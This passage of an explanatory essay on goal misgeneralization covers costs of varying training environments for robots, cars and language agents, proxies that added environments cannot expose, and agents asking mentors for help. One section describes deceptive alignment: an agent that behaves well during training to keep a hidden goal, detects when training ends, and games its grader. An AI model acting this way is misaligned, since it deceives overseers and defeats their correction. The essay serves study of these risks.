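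Conditional proxies are harder to find because they fail in so few levels. With coin-toss placement, among 3.1 million new levels, about 3,000 would expose a proxy of order 10, about three would expose one of order 20, and almost certainly none would expose one of order 30. No experiment has tested whether ACCEL's success at a share of 0.001 percent carries over to such proxies. If it did, search could handle them up to order 16, compared with order 3 for random sampling that needs a 10 percent share.

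It may be too optimistic, because editing works only if regret gives the search some direction. Suppose the mouse goes wrong only when ten features take particular values together. A level with nine of these values has zero regret, so its regret doesn't indicate that it is one edit away from a failure. The assumption that similar levels have similar regret is false here, and the program searches at random again.

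A proxy that adds up many weak influences may be much easier to expose this way. The mouse that gives 50 points to the cheese and 1 point to each of 100 other features goes wrong in only one random level out of 11 million. But if it chooses partly at random, with odds that depend on the scores, its regret rises slightly each time a feature moves away from the cheese. A program that kept the edits that raised regret could get from a typical level, with 50 features away from the cheese, to a failure, with 76 away, in 26 steps. It would need precise estimates of regret to detect the first few increases.

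No published experiment seems to have measured how the amount of search needed grows with the number of correlated features. The closest experiment is the test with copies of the dish, in which the search methods raised the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount however many channels marked the dish. Those copies added no new proxies, so the result shows only that search can work with one conspicuous proxy. Recent work has concentrated on estimating regret and on the agent's general ability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, restates the guarantee that an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions. Such an agent would have no proxies left that make it fail solvable levels, but the guarantee doesn't establish how many levels a program must search to produce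 one.

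## What environment variety costs outside simple games

Most of the level counts so far come from generators that produce a new maze in a fraction of a second. In the cheese games, an agent could train on about 1.6 million mazes in 40 minutes on one graphics processor. But to train a robot to work in people's kitchens, someone has to travel to each kitchen, set up the equipment and spend time there. Engineers who train language models to use software have to write each program the model practises on, or pay for another model to write it. When each environment takes this much work or money, it matters a great deal whether a method needs 30 of them or 30,000.

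### Robot demonstrations in up to 32 places

Robots often learn a task by imitation instead of from rewards. A person demonstrates the task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from camera images. In this research, an environment is usually a place, such as one kitchen or desk, where people record many demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measures how well such robots do in new places as the number of training places grows.

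They concentrated on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and puts it on a mouse pad, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they didn't have to take the robot with them. The researchers trained policies on 1 to 32 environments, each with its own objects, and tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. Testers gave each step 0 to 3 points, and the table gives the total as a share of the maximum.

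| Training environments | Pouring | Mouse on pad | Power law fitted to the mouse scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The Tsinghua team describes these results with a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Fitting one to the mouse scores gives, for N environments,

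1 − score ≈ 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

By this formula, each doubling of the number of environments removes about 38 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. A score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, as the team predicts.

That prediction is shaky. The formula gives an impossible negative score for one environment, overestimates the scores for 2 to 16 and underestimates the score for 32, so its straight line doesn't match the bend in the real curve. If the improvement from 16 to 32 environments continued at the same rate, about 140 environments would reach 0.99. The same kind of fit to the pouring scores gives about 3,200. The team also recognizes that some errors may remain however many environments it adds, but six data points are too few to estimate how many errors. It left the prediction for others to check.

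Scores had not levelled off at 32 environments, but adding demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 environments. Once there were 16 environments, recording several objects in each was hardly better than recording one. The robot also had more trouble with new environments than with new objects. It scored above 0.8 on both tasks with unfamiliar objects after training on eight objects in one environment, but 0.69 and 0.60 in unfamiliar environments after training on one object in eight environments.

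The team then used its recommended 32 environments and 50 demonstrations per environment for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5 and 90 percent of trials in new places. If the afternoon lasted four hours, each combination of place and object took about 15 minutes of one person's time. At that rate, 1,191 combinations would take about 300 person-hours, which is feasible for a single task.

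### Household chores in 104 places

Longer chores need more time in each place. *π0.5* (2025), a technical report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls two-armed wheeled robots. The data for these robots include about 400 hours of chores in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home.

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the number of unique samples the same, so a version with more locations had less data from each. They then tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none of the versions had seen. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed.

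Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. Physical Intelligence's (2025) announcement of the model describes the improvement as steady and doesn't claim that it had stopped. The 104-location version did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test rooms themselves. So the unfamiliarity of the rooms no longer explained much of the remaining error, just as the unfamiliarity of new levels no longer does in Procgen once the generalization gap has closed.

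Besides data from the 104 locations, the model trained on data from fixed robot arms in many other homes, from laboratory robots and from the web. When asked to pick up a kind of object missing from the robot data, the full model chose the right object 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when it was trained without the fixed-arm data from other homes. The Tsinghua team's pouring robot also depended on earlier training. It scored 0.90 with a visual network already trained on a large collection of images, and 0.03 when the same network had no earlier training. A laboratory that had to pay for all this data itself would spend much more than the counts of 32 or 104 places suggest.

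### Success in a new place and the intended goal

These curves mostly measure whether a robot completes its task in a new place. They don't show whether it learned the intended goal. The pouring task has a correlated feature that adding more places would never expose. In every environment, the red coaster is about 10 centimetres to the right of the mug, so a robot that has learned to put the bottle on the coaster gets the same score, in training and in the tests, as one that has learned to put it 10 centimetres to the right of the mug. The distinguishing share for this proxy would still be zero after 1,191 environments.

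Moving the coaster to the other side of the mug in some demonstrations would separate the two goals and take only seconds. Changing something within a place can therefore take far less effort than finding a new place, and it can also be far more useful against a known proxy. A robot that would overfill the mug could still get full marks in the tests, because the testers sealed the bottles and judged the pouring by the position of the bottle's mouth.

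One of the tests in *π0.5* comes closer to measuring the goal. The robot sees five objects and is told to move one that the researchers placed farther away than the others. A robot that takes the nearest object will fail, and the researchers expected one that can't understand the instruction to choose correctly about 20 percent of the time. When the object belonged to a familiar category, the full model chose correctly 86 percent of the time.

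This rate also rose with the number of training locations, so training in more places can help a robot follow instructions instead of a simple shortcut. But the test doesn't show whether the robots stopped relying on the shortcut or just learned to recognize more objects. It also covered only a shortcut the researchers had already thought of, so the result gives no information about others.

### Changing one factor at a time

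If a place is easy to change, a designer has to decide which changes to combine. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied a robot arm that puts a fork into a container on a kitchen counter. They varied five factors, each with four values: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the texture of its surface.

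Recording every combination of five factors with four values each would take 4^5 = 1,024 settings. Gao and colleagues instead started from one base setting and changed one factor at a time. Each factor has three values besides its base value, so this takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 settings. At 10 demonstrations per setting, that is 160 demonstrations instead of 10,240. In general, N factors with k values each have k^N combinations, but changing one factor at a time takes only 1 + N(k − 1) settings. A sixth factor with four values would raise the number of combinations to 4,096 and the number of one-at-a-time settings to 19.

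The saving depends on whether the robot can combine changes it has only seen separately. Each of the ten pairs of factors has nine combinations in which both factors differ from the base, which makes 90 tests. Gao and colleagues also compared a staircase design, which changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. They tested some robots in two new kitchens, where the surfaces, lighting and surrounding objects also differed. Some robots also learned from BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations.

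| Training data from the original kitchen | BridgeData V2 as well? | Two changed factors, successes out of 90 | New kitchens, successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | Yes | 22 | 1 |
| One factor at a time | No | 28 | 11 |
| One factor at a time | Yes | 59 | 24 |
| Staircase | No | Not tested | 0 |
| Staircase | Yes | Not tested | 31 |

The robots therefore needed both the deliberate variation and the older data. Even then, success depended on which factors changed together. When a new type of fork was combined with a change in any other factor, the robot succeeded in 8 of 9 tests for each pairing. When a new fork position was combined with a new table height, it succeeded in only 2 of 9. Gao and colleagues suggest that both of these factors change how the arm has to move, so the robot needs a grasp it has never seen. Such failures come from a lack of skill, so they don't show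 that the robot had learned a wrong goal.

Simulations by the same researchers, in which each factor had ten values, give a little evidence about what happens as the number of factors grows. With two factors, designs that relied on the robot to combine changes performed nearly as well as training on all 100 combinations, and needed only about 20 changes to the scene. With five factors, and so 100,000 combinations, performance was lower, and only the staircase design did substantially better than picking settings at random. Showing the robot varied combinations seems to become more important as factors are added, but two data points are too few to establish how quickly this need grows.

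When training changes only one factor at a time, it also never penalizes a rule that fails only when two factors change together. The mazes in which no level separated both the dish and the lamp from the cheese had the same weakness.

Sixteen settings are enough to avoid this. With five factors of four values each, a covering array can pair every value of each factor with every value of every other factor exactly once in 16 settings. It would have shown the robot all 90 of the tested pairs, but it requires more rearranging of the kitchen. Any two settings differ in four of the five factors, so going through all 16 takes 60 changes after the initial set-up, compared with 15 for the staircase. Gao and colleagues didn't test this design, so it isn't known whether the robot would have learned more from it.

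### Rare situations on the road

Nobody can schedule a rare event on a public road the way a kitchen designer can raise the table whenever it is useful. Suppose a situation arises on average once every M miles, independently of what happened before. The probability that a car drives m miles without meeting it is e^(−m/M). To have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, the car has to drive M × ln 20 miles, or about 3M.

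To have a 95 percent chance of meeting a situation that arises once in M miles, a fleet of test cars must drive about 3 × M miles. If the situation arises once in 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need almost 14 years. A company can use the same formula to work out how far its cars must drive without a certain kind of accident before it can be 95 percent confident that the accident happens less than once in M miles. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation is the classic treatment of this problem.

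One example of a situation is rarely enough to train on. A car might learn to follow the vehicle in front through a junction instead of obeying the traffic light. These two goals call for different actions when the vehicle in front runs a red light. If that happens once in 100,000 miles on average, the car would have to drive about 300,000 miles for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. The agents in Cheese on a Dish succeeded after more than about 10,000 distinguishing levels. If the car needed as many examples, the same fleet would have to drive a billion miles, which would take about 46 years.

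Combinations are even harder to find. If each of several independent conditions holds in 1 percent of miles, three of them hold together in one mile out of a million, and four in one out of 100 million. Each condition added to the combination therefore multiplies the distance needed by 100. In a maze where coin tosses place the features, each feature added to the combination roughly doubles the number of levels needed.

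With simulators and test tracks, developers don't have to wait for a combination of conditions to occur on the road. Four conditions that are each either present or absent have 16 combinations, and a test team can stage each one as often as it wants. The work then lies in building the scenarios. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that training a driving system on real roads is inefficient and risks accidents, but that hand-built simulations take a lot of resources and cover a limited range of scenarios. Staged tests also don't show how common a situation is. If a car fails in two of the 16 scenarios, its developers know what to train it on, but they need road data to estimate how often it would fail in traffic.

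### New environments for language agents

For language models that act as agents, an environment is usually a piece of software with its own tools and rules, so it corresponds to a whole game rather than one level. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish adding environments from adding tasks or recorded attempts within the same environment. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles. They set aside 50 for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better on the unseen ones. In a separate experiment, training an already heavily trained model on all 400 raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing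 its original training raised the score by 0.5 points and used more than three times the computation.

*Agent-World* (2026) used language models to build 1,978 environments with databases and tools. Models trained in them did better on three sets of tool-use tests than models trained in environments built with earlier methods. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments, because the methods differ in other ways too.

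The gains may shrink as environments are added. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments improved tool use more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step also added more environments (25 versus 10), which weakens this as evidence of diminishing returns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, call the shrinking benefit of additional environments a key challenge, and Li and colleagues say researchers still have to establish scaling laws for environments. These studies also measure task success, which would rise in the same way if a model learned to satisfy the program that checks its answers in every environment.

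### One price, three growth rates

The cost of separating a goal from its proxies depends on the price of each environment and on how the number of environments needed grows with the number of features. Suppose each environment costs $200, enough for four hours in a home at $50 an hour. The table applies this price to the growth rates from the counting arguments and the theory of invariant learning. The logarithmic rows assume placement by coin toss and a 1 percent chance of missing a proxy.

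| Growth in the number of environments | 10 features | 20 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, single-feature proxies | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,800 | $3,400 |
| Logarithmic, proxies that combine three features | $17,200 | $20,600 | $28,000 | $38,400 |
| Linear, one more environment than features | $2,200 | $4,200 | $20,200 | $200,200 |
| Exponential, every combination of features | $204,800 | $210 million | $2.5 × 10^32 | About $2 × 10^303 |

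A well-funded laboratory could afford any amount in the first three rows. If the number of environments grows exponentially, the cost becomes unaffordable somewhere between 20 and 30 features. Even if each environment cost a thousandth as much, the same budget would cover only about ten more features.

The linear row covers features that nobody can rearrange, so it is not a direct alternative to the logarithmic row. A robotics team that can move the dishes in a home but not the windows could face logarithmic growth for some features and linear growth for others.

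These amounts cover data that rule out the proxies, but a learner may need far more data before it stops relying on them. If a robot needed 10,000 examples in which a proxy fails, as the agents in Cheese on a Dish seemed to, and half of all environments provided one, it would need 20,000 environments. Those would cost $4 million, even with a single proxy. The real number could be much lower, because a demonstration shows the robot what it should have done, but no one has measured it for robots.

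Rearranging objects within a home would also reduce the cost. If a person could move the relevant objects and record another demonstration for $1, then 20,000 rearrangements would cost $20,000. They could be spread over the about 100 homes that the robot needs anyway to become competent. At $200 each, those homes would cost another $20,000.

The required reliability can affect cost more than the number of features does. Under the power law for the mouse task, a score of 0.99 takes 1,191 environments, or about $240,000. A score of 0.999 would take about 29 times as many and cost almost $7 million, if the formula held that far. By comparison, in the logarithmic rows of the table, going from 10 features to 1,000 only about doubles the cost.

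## Correlations that more environments do not break

Adding training levels doesn't help against a proxy that earns the full reward in every level the generator can produce. For example, a million kitchens wouldn't expose a pouring robot that aims 10 centimetres to the right of the mug, as long as the coaster is always there. Better optimization doesn't help either. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training can end at a proxy-seeking policy whenever the share of distinguishing levels, α, is at most the tolerance ε. If α is zero, this holds even when ε is zero, so a perfect training algorithm could still produce a proxy-seeking policy.

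### Features the generator can't vary

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an agent with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If the reward depends only on the lamp, an agent that seeks light and an agent that seeks button presses behave identically, because both press the button as often as they can. An environment generator could vary the room's size, colours and furniture forever without separating the two goals, as long as its code connects the button to the lamp.

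The reward comes ten seconds after the press, so a person who read the training record could work out that it must be for the light. But training selects agents by their behavior, and these two behave the same way.

An engineer who thinks of the wiring can add a parameter that disconnects the button in some rooms. This may be impossible with Procgen's seeds or someone else's simulator. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) therefore vary features inside the agent, without changing the simulator. Their agent processes images with CLIP, a network that gives similar representations to a picture of something and to its name. They alter this representation instead of the image because image-editing models are slow, need a lot of computation and are prone to errors. This could make the lamp look different to the agent, but it can't change what the button does. The designer also has to be able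 to name the feature.

### Features nobody has noticed

A feature the designer hasn't noticed can still vary by luck. If the generator for the fork maze has a parameter for the source of the hum, a designer who randomizes every parameter will break the correlation between the hum and the cheese without having thought about it. A feature that comes with something the designer chose is a greater danger.

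*Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* gives the example of a bird classifier that relies on the background. Photographs collected to show ducks also tend to show ponds. According to the paper, labelled data alone can't prevent the classifier from relying on the background, so the designer has to supply other information. The usual remedies are to label the spurious feature in each example or to add labelled data in which it is balanced. For a large dataset, either can take nearly as much annotation as the original labels did, and someone first has to suspect that the classifier is using the background.

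Features that aren't objects are especially easy to miss. In the coloured-spheres task, for example, the partner always knew the right order during training. Google DeepMind (2022) points out that the agent could later observe the penalties it got for following a partner that didn't know the order. But the penalties no longer changed its policy, because training was over.

A language model might help find such features, since its training text describes many things that tend to occur together. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses one to assess an agent's policies during training. If the model's output suggests that a mouse may be heading for the corner, the designer can treat the corner as a feature to vary. But the designer can't tell from the suggestions alone whether any features are missing.

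### Features that hold throughout training

A designer who knows about the hum can add a parameter for it, but no parameter can vary whether a training level is part of training. A mouse could therefore learn to fetch the cheese during training and run to the corner afterwards. For this proxy, α is zero no matter which levels the generator produces. After training, the mouse would fail in most mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

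The program that grades an agent's work is nearly as hard to remove. "Do the task" and "satisfy the grader" earn the same reward wherever the grader is right, and a level without a grader gives no reward to learn from. Adding environments doesn't change this. Zhang and colleagues define an environment as a set of rules that includes the signals it returns, such as scores or software test results, so every new training environment includes a grader. Using different kinds of grader would penalize a narrow proxy such as "make the software tests pass", but not "satisfy whatever is doing the grading".

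The mouse can follow its rule only if it observes some sign that training is over. Designers can hide or vary many of these signs, but *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists several that would be hard to eliminate. An agent may run for longer after training, build up more memories, or move from a simulator to the real world. It might also wait for the solution to a problem that nobody could solve during training. The paper's example is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Designers can't put the factors in a training level if they don't know them.

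A mouse that happened to learn such a rule would be an odd accident. The paper's more serious concern is an agent that behaves well in training in order to keep its goal, which it calls deceptive alignment. Its example is a grid with a corner A, which earns the reward, and a corner B, which the agent wants to reach. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training:

- If the agent goes to B in a training episode, training changes its goal to A. It reaches B once in total.
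- If the agent goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three.

The agent therefore achieves more of its goal by going to A until training ends. It has a reason to pretend only if its goal extends beyond the current episode, it understands what training rewards, and it expects training to end. The 2019 paper treats such agents as hypothetical and calls its analysis of how they might develop speculative.

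### Levels without a trustworthy reward

Sometimes a designer can build levels that separate the goal from the proxy but can't score behavior in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in these levels, but they warn that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a cleaning robot that has learned to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the floor gets clean. In a room with a potted plant, the robot can fill its vacuum cleaner with soil instead of cleaning the floor. Suppose the designer adds plants to the training rooms but calculates the reward by weighing the dust bag. The weight was a good measure of cleaning in rooms without plants, but in the new rooms it rewards the robot for vacuuming soil from the pots. Adding more rooms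 with plants would then strengthen the proxy goal of collecting dust.

Reward errors also make distinguishing levels less effective. Suppose the grader gives 1 point to the intended behaviour in a fraction q of these levels, and mistakenly to the proxy behaviour in the rest. Pursuing the proxy then earns, on average, q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, fewer points per distinguishing level. If the grader is always right and the tolerance is 1 percent, the proxy falls outside the tolerance once distinguishing levels make up more than 1 percent of training. If the grader is right 60 percent of the time, the proxy earns only 0.2 fewer points per distinguishing level, and the share has to exceed 5 percent. At 50 percent, both behaviours earn the same on average, so no share is enough.

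Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behaviour there. For example, a designer might not know how to score every use of a room with a plant, but could still reward the robot for leaving the plant alone. They don't offer a method for this.

When a system fails, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked the right training environments or the right reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, competently answered questions that its developers hadn't intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the conjecture that this came from goal misgeneralization instead of a faulty reward. More varied training would have been the remedy in that case, but if the reward was at fault, more variety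 alone would have reinforced the mistake.

### Open-ended worlds

Open-ended training continually produces new worlds, with new rules as well as new layouts, and is meant to avoid the limits of a single generator. Zhang and colleagues compare building these worlds with purpose-written programs, which are easier to control and verify, and with generative world models (simulators learned from data), which offer broader coverage. A world model might vary features for which nobody wrote a parameter, such as whether the button works. But the correctness of its rewards is harder to check, so a designer may gain distinguishing levels but be unable to score them.

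Richer worlds also contain more features. Suppose a simple generator varies 15 of 20 correlated features, while an open-ended one varies 950 of 1,000. The open-ended generator varies a larger share of its features (95 percent, compared with 75 percent), but it leaves 50 single-feature proxies intact, while the simple generator leaves 5.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* made a similar argument in 2019. A more complex environment contains more potential proxies, and an agent saves more computation by pursuing one directly. The paper compares this to evolution. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later, which is much more complicated than caring about pain directly.

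The paper also considers adversarial training, which searches a very wide range of environments for ones where the agent's goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. If training favours goals with short descriptions, an intended goal that takes 20 bits to describe competes with about a million shorter ones, and a 30-bit goal with about a billion. The paper concludes that ruling out all the shorter goals gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex.

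This is too pessimistic for goals that often conflict with the intended one. If each goal fails in a random half of the levels, as single-feature proxies do in the fork maze, 27 levels rule out a million goals with 99 percent confidence, and 37 rule out a billion. Goals that rarely or never conflict with the intended one are hard to rule out.

Greater capability adds to these cases, because a more capable network can tell a simulator from a real kitchen and so can follow a rule that depends on the difference. *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that enough training in sufficiently diverse environments will eventually force an agent to represent the intended goal. But the agent may represent it only as a fact about what training rewards, and keep a different goal of its own. The agent that wants to reach corner B, for example, has to know that training rewards reaching A.

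An agent that plans better will pursue a wrong goal more effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent with one component that predicts the consequences of its actions and another that scores those consequences. If the scores are systematically biased, better predictions can increase the harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they expect more capable systems to be better at finding or building the rare levels that expose a proxy. Neither paper tests which effect is larger. Searching for these levels can help only if the proxy fails in some level the search can reach and the reward there is correct.

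### Proxies that may do no harm

A proxy that fits every training level is a problem only if the agent learns it and later encounters situations where the proxy fails. There are reasons to expect that most such proxies won't meet both conditions.

Networks never learn most of the rules that fit their training. A mouse that fetches cheese during training and then switches goals needs a longer rule than one that always fetches cheese, and earns no extra reward in training. A learner that prefers simple rules should therefore favor always fetching cheese. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that simplicity may not favor the intended goal, because there are many more proxies than intended goals, and in most cases several proxies are probably simpler. Both arguments can be right, since one simple proxy can cause trouble even if the agent ignores billions of complicated ones.

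Prior knowledge may also favour the intended reading. A designer can tell a language model to "fetch the cheese", and its training data contains these words in many different contexts where cheese has nothing to do with corners. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that such language agents have beliefs and desires and plan accordingly, so ordinary psychology can predict what they will do, and that this helps to resolve goal misgeneralization.

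Describing a goal in words helps only if the description controls the behaviour, and several experiments suggest that it may not:

- Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *ALFRED-L*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. They found that the agents weren't sensitive enough to changes in their instructions.
- Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, changed the instructions and images given to robot models. A model that relies on its instructions should fail when they stop making sense, but these models often coped with extreme changes to the wording. They were more vulnerable to changes in what they saw, which suggests that they relied on visual correlations.
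- Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, used a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice was often inexplicable.

These agents learned to connect instructions with actions mostly from the task itself, so they are a weak test of what broad pretraining can do. The robots in *π0.5*, trained on much more varied data, followed instructions better as the number of training locations grew. But pretraining doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the language model Gopher was given a few dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question. A much newer model would probably get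 this example right, but the designer of a harder task can't assume that the model's prior knowledge will resolve every ambiguity.

Some of the proxies that agents learn will be harmless. If every café that buys the pouring robot keeps its coasters 10 centimetres to the right of the mugs, the robot's proxy never causes a mistake. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the loss after training depends on β, the share of levels met then that are distinguishing. A proxy with an α of zero causes no loss if β is also zero. For ordinary features, β is often small, because the regularities that shaped the training data also hold elsewhere. It can grow if customers rearrange their cafés or if someone sets out to make the robot fail. For the proxy that depends on being in training, β is not small, because every level the agent meets after training is outside training.

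### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A designer who can't produce the separating levels can still try to catch the failure during deployment, relying on the agent to recognize an unfamiliar situation and hand the decision to a supervisor. The designer doesn't need to name the feature or have a parameter for it, and the supervisor's judgement replaces the missing reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this approach for when no separating level is available before deployment.

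Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested letting an agent ask an expert for help in CoinRun. They trained the agent with the coin at the far right and the expert, a second agent, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with displaced coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the agent's action for that step.

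In the simplest version, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty. With each, the agent collected the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and the measures did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin.

How often the agent asked is a further sign that it didn't notice the coin. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold for asking so that the agent would have asked in a certain percentage of steps on its training levels. In the new levels, it asked in very nearly the same percentage, so moving the coin had little effect on the agent's overall uncertainty.

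Another method used an anomaly detector, which learns what observations look like in training and measures how much a new one differs. It worked better on the agent's internal representation than on the raw image, where a coin covers very few pixels. But asking the expert for help at random steps worked about as well as the detector, and significantly better than any of the uncertainty measures. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert probably often stepped in before the agent had passed the coin.

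To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on levels with displaced coins. A real designer wouldn't have these levels, but the rules show what is possible. Both did far better than the other methods, and even better than the expert playing alone. They differed in when they asked:

| What the asking rule observed | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
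|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that took the image as input had learned to request help with the coin. The other rule tended to request help near ledges, where the expert's help with a jump often led to a coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. When a proxy earns the full reward in every training level, there is little pressure on a network to represent the intended goal separately. An agent may therefore be unable to detect the features that would reveal its mistake.

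Asking also takes the supervisor's time. Trinh and colleagues report how often the agent asked but don't assign a penalty to asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward for every step under the expert's control. The penalty is a chosen fraction, from 0 to 1, of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 8 points in 100 steps, or 0.08 per step, and the fraction is one half, the penalty is 0.04 points per step. Handing over the whole episode then leaves 4 of the 8 points, while asking in 10 of the 100 steps subtracts 0.4.

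Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently the best, and all of them fell far short of the best possible rule. The researchers attribute this gap to the simple kinds of rule the methods use.

Before seeing the new environment, designers also have to choose a rule for when the agent should ask an expert for help. Danesh and colleagues train a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a small number of levels, use the full agent as the expert, and pick the rule that works best on the training levels. The weak copy fails because it lacks practice, so this method favours rules that detect a lack of skill. It may not favour rules that detect a wrong goal in a confident, competent agent. The method also requires a rough estimate of how well the agent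 will perform in the new environment, which is hard to make if nobody has noticed the feature that will cause the agent to fail.
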